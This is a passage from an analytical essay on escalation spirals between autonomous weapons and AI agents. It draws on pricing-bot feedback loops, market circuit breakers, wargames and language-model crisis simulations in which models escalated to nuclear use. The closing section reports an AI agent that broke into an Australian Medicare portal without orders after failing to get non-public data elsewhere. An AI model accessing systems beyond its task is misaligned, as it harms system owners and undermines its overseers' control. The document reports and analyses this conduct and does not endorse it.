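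Each rule makes sense alone, and profnath's was meant to undercut the other seller. Together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every day. The recorded prices match this rate, since eight such increases take the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw on his second day to within $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. At that rate, the price would take about 52 days to climb from $100 to the peak.

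The pricing programs acted only once a day, but a spiral can develop slowly if nobody is watching. Speed matters in war because a spiral can run its course before the people watching can stop it. On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Four days later the price was back up to $237.19 (Anderson, 2011, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*), apparently because somebody had corrected it without changing the pricing rules.

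### Why exchanges can call a halt and armies can't

*Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide from the SEC, the US market regulator, describes two kinds of automatic halt now used on American exchanges. The first applies to the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again if the fall reaches 13 percent. Neither of these halts applies near the end of the day. A fall of 20 percent ends trading until the next day. The second kind pauses trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a band around its average for the previous five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds.

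Market-wide trading halts existed before 2010, but the lowest threshold was a 10 percent fall in the Dow, as the SEC explained when it announced new halt rules. The Dow fell slightly less than that in the flash crash. A threshold that suits a slow crash may not be triggered by a fast one that reverses itself.

A halt works because every trade passes through the exchange. The exchange can stop buyers and sellers at the same moment, and each trader can see that the others have stopped. During the five-second halt in 2010, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and the low price gave some of them a reason to buy. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices.

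In war, nobody can halt both sides' weapons the way an exchange can halt trading, and a side that ceases fire cannot be sure that the other has done the same. Nobody can undo the sinking of a ship, as an exchange can cancel a trade. A falling price also attracts buyers, who help stop the fall, whereas heavier gunfire does not automatically bring in anyone who wants to end the fighting.

### A model of the exchange

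A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the effect of speed. Suppose A fires one shot by mistake. B's software answers each incoming shot with 1.1 shots on average, and A's software answers each of B's with 1.2. Each round, made up of B's answer and then A's, therefore multiplies A's fire by 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32. In round *n*, A fires an average of 1.32^*n* shots, which is about 195 in round 19 and 258 in round 20.

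A's fire passes 200 shots a round after about 20 rounds, by which time the two sides have fired almost 2,000 shots between them. This takes about 40 seconds if each round lasts two seconds. If each round lasts five minutes, it takes about an hour and 40 minutes, which gives the two governments time to telephone each other.

Whether the exchange grows at all depends on the two multipliers together, just as Eisen observed of the book prices.

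| A's shots per incoming shot | B's shots per incoming shot | Growth per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.32 | Grows, doubling about every two and a half rounds |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | Grows, doubling about every nine rounds |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | Dies out after about 25 shots from A and 20 from B |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | Dies out after about 2.5 shots from A and 1.25 from B |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Dies out after about 10 shots in all |

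People's control over the exchange depends on how many rounds occur before they can react. If each round takes two seconds, an officer who needs 30 seconds to understand and stop the exchange can stop it only after 15 rounds, when the fire has increased 64-fold. If each round takes five minutes, the same officer can act before the first one ends.

The multipliers describe whole forces, and a force can overreact even when each of its boats is restrained. Suppose eight boats detect the same incoming shot and each fires back an average of 0.15 shots. The group then fires back an average of 1.2 shots. Eight human crews would probably not all react alike, as Scharre notes, but boats with the same software share the same rules and flaws.

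### Testing the argument

The model leaves out a lot, including the time weapons take to reach their targets. A missile flying at 250 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, takes two and a half minutes to cover 37.5 kilometers, so a round of attack and reply between two ships at that distance would take about five minutes. Shells from small naval guns cover a kilometer in about a second, so boats that close could complete a round in two seconds. Travel time therefore rules out a 40-second missile war across the Taiwan Strait, but boats near a reef could still fight a gun battle that short.

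Missile flight time also helps less than it seems to if software reacts to launches instead of hits. Each side can then fire its reply within seconds of detecting the other's missiles, so the decisions are made before any missile lands. Operators can abort some missiles in flight, but only if they realize in time that they should.

Ammunition is another limit. If each boat in the model carried 50 shots, both would run out in about 20 seconds, so a duel between two patrol boats can't grow very large by itself. To grow further, it has to draw in other craft, for example through software that shares target data across a fleet. In a fleet of a hundred boats, a mistaken entry in that data could reach every boat at once, and each would have its own ammunition to fire.

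Many automatic defenses cannot contribute to an escalation spiral because they shoot only at approaching objects. When Phalanx destroys a missile, it does not fire at the ship that launched it, so its multiplier in the model is zero. But the approaching object may be a craft that its owner wants to protect. If a ship shoots down a drone that came too close, the crew sees this as self-defense, but software on other drones in the group may classify it as an attack. Such cases are becoming more common as armed drones and uncrewed boats spread.

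Commanders have good reason to keep control of their weapons, since a weapon that starts an unwanted battle ruins its owner's plans too. CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024) reports that many Chinese experts were worried about "untrustworthy" AI and that the PLA's centralized decision-making might hold back its use. Jacob Stokes, a CNAS analyst, said then that none of the PLA's lethal power appeared to have "meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI". This caution is a reason to doubt predictions of hyperwar, in which machines run most of a campaign, but a weaker reason to doubt the risk of flash war. A commander can keep every important decision and still automate the last few seconds of a boat's defense, and two boats set up this way are enough to start the feedback.

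Despite secrecy, rivals can learn some of how each other's systems behave, because their craft meet often in peacetime and each side can record how close it can get before the other turns or sounds a warning. But these encounters reveal little about how the software responds to gunfire, and an update can change that response overnight.

No militaries are publicly known to have fought a flash war. The war in Ukraine is a poor test of the risk, despite its enormous number of drones. People still control most of them, and because the two states were already fighting, an escalation between automated systems would be hard to distinguish from the rest of the battle.

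The objections narrow the argument, but it is still worth taking seriously. It is strongest for a crisis in which neither side has decided to fight, but many armed, uncrewed craft patrol within gun range of their rivals, with orders to return fire and unreliable links to their operators. Contested waters near China could look like this in the 2030s if both navies carry out their plans. The argument may also apply to computer networks, because attacks there arrive almost instantly. It is weakest for long-range missiles that fire only on human orders.

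Even then, human orders may not be enough if people have too little time to check their software's output. In a fictional scenario from the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2018), American and Chinese leaders authorize a limited nuclear exchange after less than two hours, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. Each side believes it is defending itself against an imminent attack. Because the scenario is fictional, it can't show how likely such an exchange is. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law raises a similar concern about real commanders, who might have minutes to respond to a warning of tanks or paratroopers and no practical way to verify it, so their judgment could become "a procedural step".

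### What one military can do alone

Unlike a mutual rule never to fire first, a limit on return fire can be adopted by one side without the other's agreement. If A answers each shot with 1.2 shots, B can keep the exchange from growing by answering each of A's with an average of fewer than 1/1.2, or about 0.83. In the model, restraint also protects B, since cutting its response from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the number of shots it receives from 25 to 2.5.

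This works only if A's fire is purely a reaction. If A's government has ordered an attack, B gains nothing by holding back and probably loses the boat. A fixed limit is also predictable, and a rival who learned that B never attacks more than five craft in reply could send six. A navy can reduce this risk by limiting fire at other craft while letting its boats shoot down any number of incoming missiles. The limit also has to apply to the group as a whole, which is difficult when jamming keeps the boats from coordinating. If the navy divided the limit equally among eight boats in advance, the one under attack would have only an eighth of it.

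The Center's essay proposes treaties that would require an automatic pause, similar to the trading halt, in every autonomous weapon and every AI system that advises commanders. An "escalation metric" would combine measures such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If it rose too quickly, all these systems would suspend or reduce offensive action but continue surveillance. The essay acknowledges that an aggressor might gain by staying below the threshold and that defenders might suffer short-term defeats, but it describes these defeats as acceptable if they keep a skirmish from becoming a war. A country being invaded may disagree, particularly if it cannot check that the attacker's weapons contain the same pause.

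A navy acting alone could still program its boats to cease fire and withdraw after, say, ten seconds of shooting. If the other side's software only answers shots, the exchange ends almost immediately. But in a deliberate attack, a 30-second pause gives the enemy the equivalent of 15 unanswered two-second rounds. A pause long enough for people to understand what happened is even more dangerous. Five seconds was enough in Chicago because traders and their programs were ready to buy, but the operators at Three Mile Island needed eight minutes to find a closed valve. A boat that holds its fire for eight minutes within range of a real attacker is unlikely to survive unless it can get away. And if it resumes with the same rules, the spiral can start again, as it did with the book's price.

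A third option is to require human approval beyond a set point. A boat might fire its first ten shots automatically and need an officer's permission for more. This preserves a fast defense against a single attacker, but it depends on a data link to the officer. A rival could jam the link and face a boat with only ten shots. If the navy instead lets the boat keep firing when the link fails, jamming removes the safeguard.

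Approval also takes time, and people do not always de-escalate. The Gettysburg's watch took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire in 2024. According to the Center's essay, human investors deepened the flash crash by selling as prices fell. Marwala recommends "deliberate friction", including extra validation steps and limits on how quickly AI models can retrain without human oversight. Slower retraining would make a model's behavior easier to anticipate, but it would also give an enemy more time to exploit a weakness.

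These measures have few drawbacks on a peacetime patrol, when a shot is more likely to be a mistake and the navy can accept losing an uncrewed boat. The drawbacks are much greater once a war has begun. A navy could therefore make strict limits the default and let a senior commander relax them when fighting starts. This is hardest to manage in the crisis before a war, when a commander who expects an attack will want to relax the limits early and a rival who notices may conclude that an attack is coming. Changing modes under pressure can also lead to errors, as it did with the Patriot launchers in 2003.

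## Whether a clash between machines leads to war

If boats A and B sink each other near the reef and the shooting stops, each government must then decide how to respond. The risk of war depends on how often such clashes occur and how often governments escalate afterward. If there were 0.5 wrongful attacks a year, the invented figure used earlier, and one in a hundred led to war, the expected number of wars would be 0.005 a year. That gives an almost 10 percent chance of at least one war over twenty years.

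Uncrewed craft may make clashes more frequent but each clash less likely to start a war. Governments may send machines where they would not risk people, but they may also care less about losing a machine. If a switch to uncrewed patrols made clashes ten times as frequent, each clash would have to be less than a tenth as likely to start a war for the switch to reduce the overall risk of war.

### What governments did after real incidents

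On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater glider, an uncrewed craft that collects ocean data, about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines. The crew of the US survey ship Bowditch had come to recover the glider and asked for it back by radio, but the Chinese ship left with it. The United States protested, and China returned the glider five days later.

Iran's destruction of a US Navy Global Hawk on 20 June 2019 was far more dangerous. The surveillance drone cost about $130 million, and the two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off shortly before they were due. He said the strikes would probably have killed about 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States retaliated with a cyberattack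 instead. The World (2022), an American news program, concluded that the shootdown did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's explanation supports this, but he had already approved the strikes, so the loss of an unmanned aircraft still came close to causing deaths.

*Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) recounts how Russian pilots dumped fuel and flew in front of a US Reaper drone before the Black Sea collision of March 2023. The United States protested, released video of the encounter and resumed its flights, and neither side used force afterward.

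Two cases from 2025 involved many more drones. In May, India and Pakistan fought for four days after India launched missile strikes in response to a massacre of tourists in Kashmir. India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones in a single night, and Pakistan said that it shot down dozens of Indian ones. Missile strikes on air bases followed the drone raids, so using cheap machines did not keep the fighting limited. In September, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and NATO fighter jets shot down several of them. Poland requested NATO consultations, and the alliance strengthened its air defenses in the region, but NATO and Russia did not attack each other afterward.

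On 3 February 2026, an American F-35 shot down an Iranian drone that was approaching the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln in the Arabian Sea. The US military said the drone's intent was unclear. American and Iranian officials still held talks later that week. The war that began at the end of the month had other causes.

Most of these incidents were deliberate acts against craft that people were steering or had sent on a set course. None involved one state's autonomous weapon mistakenly attacking another state's forces. They are therefore decent evidence of how governments react to losing a drone, but poor evidence of how they react when a drone kills someone. In January 2024, an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan with an attack drone, and the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria even though the attacking aircraft had no crew.

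*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes how Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and a crewed Russian jet a month later. Russia publicly ignored the loss of the drone, but after losing the jet it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But the loss of people does not always bring retaliation. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States sent a large naval force to the region but never attacked.

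### Wargames with crewed and uncrewed losses

Real incidents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having a crew on board, so Lin-Greenberg ran the same simulated crisis repeatedly and changed only the aircraft. He recruited 28 people with military experience, assigned them randomly to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a crewed MC-12 for the other three, who were told that its four crew members had died.

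None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three crewed-aircraft teams did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whether or not the aircraft was crewed, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group one time in 35, which makes the result suggestive for such a small experiment. The teams' discussions also fit the result. One officer on a drone team summed up its view as "We are not going to war over a Predator", while members of the crewed-aircraft teams talked about retaliation and bringing back the dead.

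After losing a drone, the drone teams worried that Katunia would take advantage of a weak response, and they proposed diplomatic protests, a higher alert level or shows of force. One team threatened to use force after any further attack and planned to send fighters to escort its drones, which would put pilots within range of the missiles that had destroyed the first drone. The crewed-aircraft teams tried to keep their strikes small. One chose a single missile launcher, and another chose hangars where it expected few casualties.

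In these games, losing a crewed aircraft always meant losing its crew, so the results cannot separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of the aircraft being crewed. To separate the two, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers using scenarios in which the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers favored a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to that of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

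The experiments leave out much of what makes a clash between machines dangerous. Katunia attacked deliberately, so nobody had to guess whether the missile had malfunctioned. No opposing team reacted to the Americans' response. Civilian leaders might also choose differently from the officers who played. The Predator was an old, inexpensive aircraft that one player called "mostly disposable". Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if repeated losses reduce a country's ability to operate.

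The American research institute RAND studied a larger fight in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its wargame set China against the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future in which all of them had autonomous forces. A move-by-move account by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organization, shows how it escalated:

1. The United States launched a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier, with little effect, and held exercises with Japan near the disputed Senkaku Islands. The allied ships set their missile defenses to full autonomy, but China only watched.
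2. On advice from its AI, China blockaded one Japanese port with a single destroyer. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
3. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that the allies had sent to hunt its submarines.
4. The allies decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
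5. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, damaging them and killing some of their sailors. The fleets withdrew, and the Americans said that they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The first deaths, she said, "really raised the temperature". The Chinese side in this game appeared to see little risk in attacking machines, but those attacks led the allies to a decision that killed people.

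RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems had caused inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa account puts more emphasis on misunderstanding. The American players could not work out what a lone destroyer was for, and the decisive attack on the submarine was deliberate. The game is therefore a better example of machine losses leading to war than of a flash war. It was also a single game with no crewed version for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from autonomy.

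RAND still inferred from it that escalation seemed least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, because people could pause and losing machines mattered less than losing people. Escalation seemed most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. The American and Japanese side was closer to the safer arrangement, but it kept having to react to China's moves.

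To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. At sea, a rival would notice such a change only if the side making it announced it, and the signal would work only if the rival believed the announcement.

### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also used large language models as players in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues tested five models from 2023 in a study summarized in a policy brief for Stanford's AI institute, HAI. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional nations over 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, and some used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer.

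Small changes to a model's instructions can greatly reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran one of these scenarios with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They added an instruction of fewer than 50 words asking the model to write down ways to reduce the risk before choosing its actions. The average escalation score fell by 57 percent, and nuclear actions fell from about six across ten simulations of eight nations (0.08 per nation in each simulation) to none.

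Reducing the randomness of the model's answers also lowered the score by up to 48 percent. Tension still grew over the 14 days under every setting. The study did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model could get a low score by giving up anything a rival demanded.

Elbaum and Panter also describe a study by Jensen and colleagues, who asked seven models about 400 international scenarios. Some models chose much more aggressive options than others, and they were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. A general claim that "AI escalates" therefore leaves out large differences between models and between the roles people give them.

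The most recent dispute is about where the tendency to escalate comes from. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, cite work by Kenneth Payne in which tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of simulations. In their own test, two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis avoided war, even after one received extra tactical weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when the researchers instructed that state to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that the goals in the game may matter more than the model's disposition. But they ran each version only a few times, and they also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They therefore cannot tell which difference mattered.

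These studies are mainly relevant to what happens after a clash. A person can question a model's advice to a president or wait for more information, whereas a patrol boat's defensive software may classify an object and fire before anyone knows there is a decision to make. A model's choice of a nuclear strike from a list is weak evidence about whether a boat will mistake a fishing vessel for an attacker. A navy that put a language model in charge of a boat's weapons would have to test the model in that role. Bad advice could still turn a small clash into a larger one, especially if tired officials trusted the model as the Patriot crews trusted their consoles.

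### Does a cheap loss encourage restraint or risk-taking?

In his theory of "remote-controlled restraint", Lin-Greenberg argues that a leader who loses a drone has less military damage to repair, less public anger to face and no prisoners to recover. In a later book, discussed in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". A government can shoot one down to show that it is serious without killing anyone, and its rival can accept the loss. CNAS similarly describes uncrewed craft as a stabilizing "half-rung", and Shugart compares them to a pressure-release valve.

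The opposing argument also starts from the lower risk to soldiers. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that governments will find it politically easier to start limited conflicts when fewer of their own soldiers die, and that some of these conflicts will grow. An article in The Forge, an Australian defense journal, also concludes that autonomous systems make unintended escalation more likely. Lin-Greenberg's evidence partly supports this view too. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft.

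The Global Hawk incident fits both arguments. According to Iran, an American patrol plane with about 35 people on board was flying nearby, and Iranian commanders chose to hit the drone instead. If that is true, the drone gave Iran a less dangerous target, and its loss gave Trump a reason to hold back. But without the drone, Iran might not have fired at all.

Shugart calls this a stability-instability paradox, in which there may be more bloodless violence between rivals while war itself becomes less likely. Whether the overall risk of war falls depends on how often clashes happen and how likely each one is to lead to war, and nobody has good estimates of either. Suppose crewed patrols produce one serious clash every ten years, with a 5 percent chance of war each time, while uncrewed patrols produce one a year, with a 1 percent chance. The expected number of wars doubles, from 0.005 to 0.01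 a year, even though each clash is less dangerous. If uncrewed patrols instead produced one clash every four years, the risk would be half that of crewed patrols.

The experiments support the claim that governments react less strongly to the loss of a drone, but this reduces the risk of escalation only when the target is uncrewed. When an autonomous boat fires on a crewed ship, the side that suffers casualties has little reason to care that the boat had no crew. CNAS considers encounters between crewed and uncrewed craft at least as likely as encounters between two uncrewed ones. A navy that replaces its crews with machines therefore makes its own losses easier to accept, but its machines can still kill a rival's sailors by mistake.

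### Would anyone believe that the system malfunctioned?

A government whose boat has killed foreign sailors by mistake will want to say quickly that it was an accident, but a government that ordered the attack might make the same claim. CNAS adds that a state may deliberately provoke a rival's craft to see how it reacts. If the craft opens fire, each government can plausibly blame the other.

An explanation is persuasive only if it is harder to give after a deliberate attack than after an accident. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an attack was accidental. If rivals claim a malfunction after 90 percent of real accidents and 80 percent of deliberate attacks, the claim raises that estimate only to 53 percent. Suppose the rival also withdraws every boat of that type and hands over its data. If states do all this after 60 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of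 deliberate attacks, the estimate rises to 86 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why withdrawing the boats and sharing the data would be more convincing than an apology. Both steps are hard to take in a crisis, because withdrawing the boats weakens a defense and the data may reveal how to defeat them.

On 9 March 2022, an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. India took two days to announce that a technical malfunction had caused an accidental launch. Pakistan found the explanation inadequate and demanded a joint investigation, which India did not accept. In August, India dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure, so the original explanation had been incomplete at best. Pakistan still did not retaliate, but it had suffered no deaths and no second missile had followed.

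The Polish case shows that a government may reject an innocent explanation. Officials in Belarus said that some of the drones had lost their way because of jamming, and Trump suggested that the incursion might have been a mistake. Prime Minister Donald Tusk publicly rejected Trump's suggestion, and the number of drones made an accident harder to believe. Poland still did not retaliate against Russia, though it too had suffered little damage.

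A country that disbelieves the explanation for an attack does not always go to war, even when many people have died. Iran never accepted the American account of the Vincennes shootdown, but about two weeks later it agreed to a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Iran was exhausted after eight years of fighting and had little to gain from a war with the United States. A country's reaction may depend less on whether it believes the explanation than on whether it is able to fight and expects another attack.

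International law does not settle the matter either. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force qualify as armed attacks. The United States rejects this threshold. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the court did not rule out that the mining of a single warship might be enough. It also looked for evidence that Iran had specifically intended to harm American ships, which suggests that an attack nobody intended may not count.

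Under the court's approach, a state would probably have a weak claim to self-defense if an attack sank an empty patrol boat, and a much stronger one if it killed a warship's crew. Even then, the state's response must be necessary and proportionate. If the state accepts that a software fault caused the attack and that the danger has passed, it will struggle to justify a strike as necessary. If it fears that the same software is about to fire again, it can more easily justify destroying the attacker's other boats of that type.

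A separate legal question is whether the state that owns the weapon broke the law. After the Vincennes shootdown, the United States argued that an honest and reasonable mistake might excuse the use of force, and several other governments appeared to agree. It is unsettled how this argument would apply to software. A court might ask whether the owner tested the weapon properly, but a government in a crisis would have to make its own judgment long before a court ruled.

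### How often wars begin by accident

The historical record is somewhat reassuring. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) found no known case of accidental war, although conflicts have sometimes grown in ways that leaders did not intend. It also cites political scientist Dan Reiter, who argued in 1995 that preemptive wars, in which a state attacks because it expects an imminent attack, almost never happen. He identified only three among the 67 interstate wars between 1816 and 1980. CNAS notes that many historians now believe Germany wanted a war and used the crisis of July 1914 to start one, although many people think of the First World War as an accident.

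The Gulf of Tonkin incident is stronger evidence that a clash can lead to war. On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox. Two nights later, in bad weather, the Maddox and another destroyer reported a second attack based on radar and sonar contacts, but there were no attacking boats. President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam within hours, and on 7 August Congress passed a resolution that he later used as authority to fight the Vietnam War.

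The contacts were false, like the ballistic missile that a Patriot battery tracked over Iraq in 2003. The destroyers' commander soon sent a message doubting many of them and recommending a full review before any further action, and Washington had that message before the strikes. CNAS adds that the defense secretary appears to have misled Congress. Johnson's officials had also drafted a congressional resolution months earlier. The mistake explains the timing of the strikes, but the administration was already willing to escalate.

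For clashes between machines, the case suggests that an error is most dangerous when leaders already have reasons to want a fight. It also shows that a false report can matter even if nobody was killed or attacked. An autonomous fleet could produce many such reports, and some would reach officials looking for a justification to fight. Those officials would be more likely to catch the mistake if they could examine the sensor data before responding, but officials in 1964 went ahead despite the doubts presented to them.

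The lack of accidental wars so far is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the statistical rule described earlier, a hundred serious incidents without a war would still be consistent with a 3 percent chance of war in each. At 0.5 incidents a year, the chance of war over twenty years would then be 26 percent. And past incidents mostly involved crews who could stop shooting and governments that had hours or days to think.

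### The pressure to fire first

According to CNAS, missiles are the main reason history may be a poor guide to a clash between the United States and China. In a naval missile battle, the side that makes the first effective attack is likely to win. China's navy relies heavily on missiles, and Chinese military doctrine emphasizes sudden attack. China's land-based missiles would also do the most damage if they hit American aircraft on the ground and ships in port.

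A simplified calculation shows why the first salvo matters. Suppose one fleet has ten ships and the other has eight. Each ship can fire four missiles and shoot down two incoming ones, and two hits disable a ship. If the smaller fleet fires first, it launches 32 missiles. The larger fleet shoots down 20, and the other 12 disable six of its ships. Its remaining four ships can fire only 16 missiles, all of which the smaller fleet can shoot down. If the larger fleet fires first, its 40 missiles are enough to disable all eight enemy ships. A commander on either side who expects a battle therefore has a strong reason to fire first.

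Whether a government should act on that reason depends on how likely it thinks an attack is. Suppose it would lose 60 units in a war if it struck first and 100 if the enemy did. Striking makes war certain, while waiting leaves some chance of peace, so it should strike only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 60 percent. If faster weapons raised the loss from being hit first to 200, the threshold would fall to 30 percent. A clash between patrol boats could raise a nervous government's estimate above that threshold.

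Nuclear weapons have the opposite effect. If any war between the two states also carried an expected loss of 1,000 units from nuclear weapons, the threshold in the original example would rise from 60 to about 96 percent. This may help explain why American and Soviet fleets did not fire on each other in October 1973, when they spent days within missile range in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war. Both navies understood the advantage of firing first, but their governments had much more to lose from a nuclear war.

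Burgess Laird, who worked on RAND's wargame, doubts that this restraint would hold if autonomous weapons threatened a country's nuclear forces. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), he imagines NATO using swarms of drones against Russian air defenses and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO means only to repel an invasion of the Baltic states, but Russia also depends on such defenses and command networks to protect and control its nuclear weapons. Russian leaders might fear losing the ability to use those weapons and escalate while they still could. Laird also worries that autonomous weapons would miss signals of restraint. If one side slowed its attacks to allow talks, the other side's software might classify the pause as an opportunity to advance.

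Laird's scenario begins after a war has started, and the missile calculation is for two fleets that are ready to fight, so neither applies to a peacetime collision or the loss of a single patrol boat. The danger of war is greatest when a clash occurs during a crisis and destroys something that one side needs for the battle it fears. If a fleet relies on three surveillance drones to find enemy ships, suddenly losing them leaves its commander unable to see whether an attack is coming, even if the drones are cheap and uncrewed.

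## Autonomous agents in computer networks

A fleet that still has all its drones can also lose sight of its enemy if an intruder disables the computers that process the drones' reports. Nobody on a passing ship could see or photograph such an attack. The intruder may be a person or an AI agent, which is a program that pursues a goal through many steps without a person choosing each one.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyber capabilities, so its idea of an unintended engagement needs adapting for computer networks. The idea depends on the use of force, which most hostile activity in networks does not involve. Copying a navy's fuel records uses no force, but deleting them so that ships cannot refuel arguably does. A workable rule is to count an operation as an engagement if it disrupts or damages a system or something that depends on it. The engagement is unintended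 if the responsible commanders did not mean to affect that system. An agent that was ordered only to read files but crashed a hospital's network would meet both conditions.

### Why intrusions are hard to interpret

Defenders usually have to react to an intrusion before it has done any damage that would reveal its purpose. Espionage and preparation for attack often begin with the same steps, since an intruder who can read a power company's control system may also be able to switch it off. Alexander Klimburg, a cybersecurity researcher in The Hague, discusses this problem in *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace*, where his essay is paired with an opposing one by Bahney, Reiber and colleagues (2021). He gives the example of a large encrypted file that an intruder leaves in a critical network. If the file has no value to a spy, the defender can often interpret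 it only as preparation for an attack, but the defender first has to find it and work out what it is for.

Attribution, or identifying who is responsible for an intrusion, takes several stages. Investigators may trace the intrusion to a computer that belongs to an uninvolved company abroad. They then have to connect that computer to a group of people, and the group to a government. If an AI agent broke in, they also have to ask whether the government that owns it ordered the break-in, since the agent could have acted without orders. A third country could also stage an intrusion to look like a rival's work, much as a spoofer can trick a drone into firing.

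A signal crosses 10,000 kilometers of optical fiber in about a twentieth of a second, far faster than a missile could. Cyber retaliation often takes much longer, because the retaliating side has to find a way into a system before disrupting it. If it already has access, it can retaliate almost instantly, which gives both sides a reason to infiltrate each other's networks in peacetime.

### A defensive response that looks like an attack

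Suppose two rivals, X and Y, are in a crisis. X has an agent that gathers information about shipping. Y's navy has automated defenses with standing permission to disable any computer that threatens its networks.

| Time | What happens | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | X's agent enters a supply network of Y's navy | The agent; its operator asked for shipping data and never mentioned this network |
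| 5 seconds | Y's software classifies the intrusion as preparation for an attack | Software, using thresholds that Y's officers set months earlier |
| 10 seconds | Y's software disables the computer that the agent is using, a rented machine in neutral country Z | Software, with permission that officers gave in advance |
| 15 seconds | A port in Z stops work because its schedules were on the same machine; X's fleet refuels there | Nobody |
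| 1 minute | X's software reports that Y has disabled the port and recommends disabling one of Y's ports in return | Software |
| 10 minutes | X's leaders must decide whether a war has begun | People |

The agent's intrusion was not an engagement, since it only read data. The damage to the port was an unintended engagement, because Y's officers had not meant to attack it. If X disabled one of Y's ports in return, that would be an intended engagement. Y's government would regard it as unprovoked, believing that it had only defended itself. X's leaders might not know that their agent had been in Y's network.

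Y could have prevented this by letting its software act only inside Y's own networks. Like Phalanx, such a defense would never strike back, but an intruder can return from another computer a minute later. Y could instead require an officer's approval before its software touches a machine abroad, and the officer could ask what else runs on that machine. X could protect itself by requiring approval for retaliation, which would at least give its staff time to check what their agents had been doing.

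The people running the port might be the first to understand what had happened, but they belong to neither side, so a contact line between X and Y would not include them.

### The Medicare portal

An AI agent has already entered a foreign government's system without orders. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent that belonged to the American company OpenAI broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with data on health spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

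The break-in was not an intended part of the research. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said of the agent, "It wasn't asked to," and OpenAI stated that its models "took actions we did not intend". The company apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and explained that the access had happened during internal training and evaluation. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese described the portal's information as non-sensitive and said investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal data.

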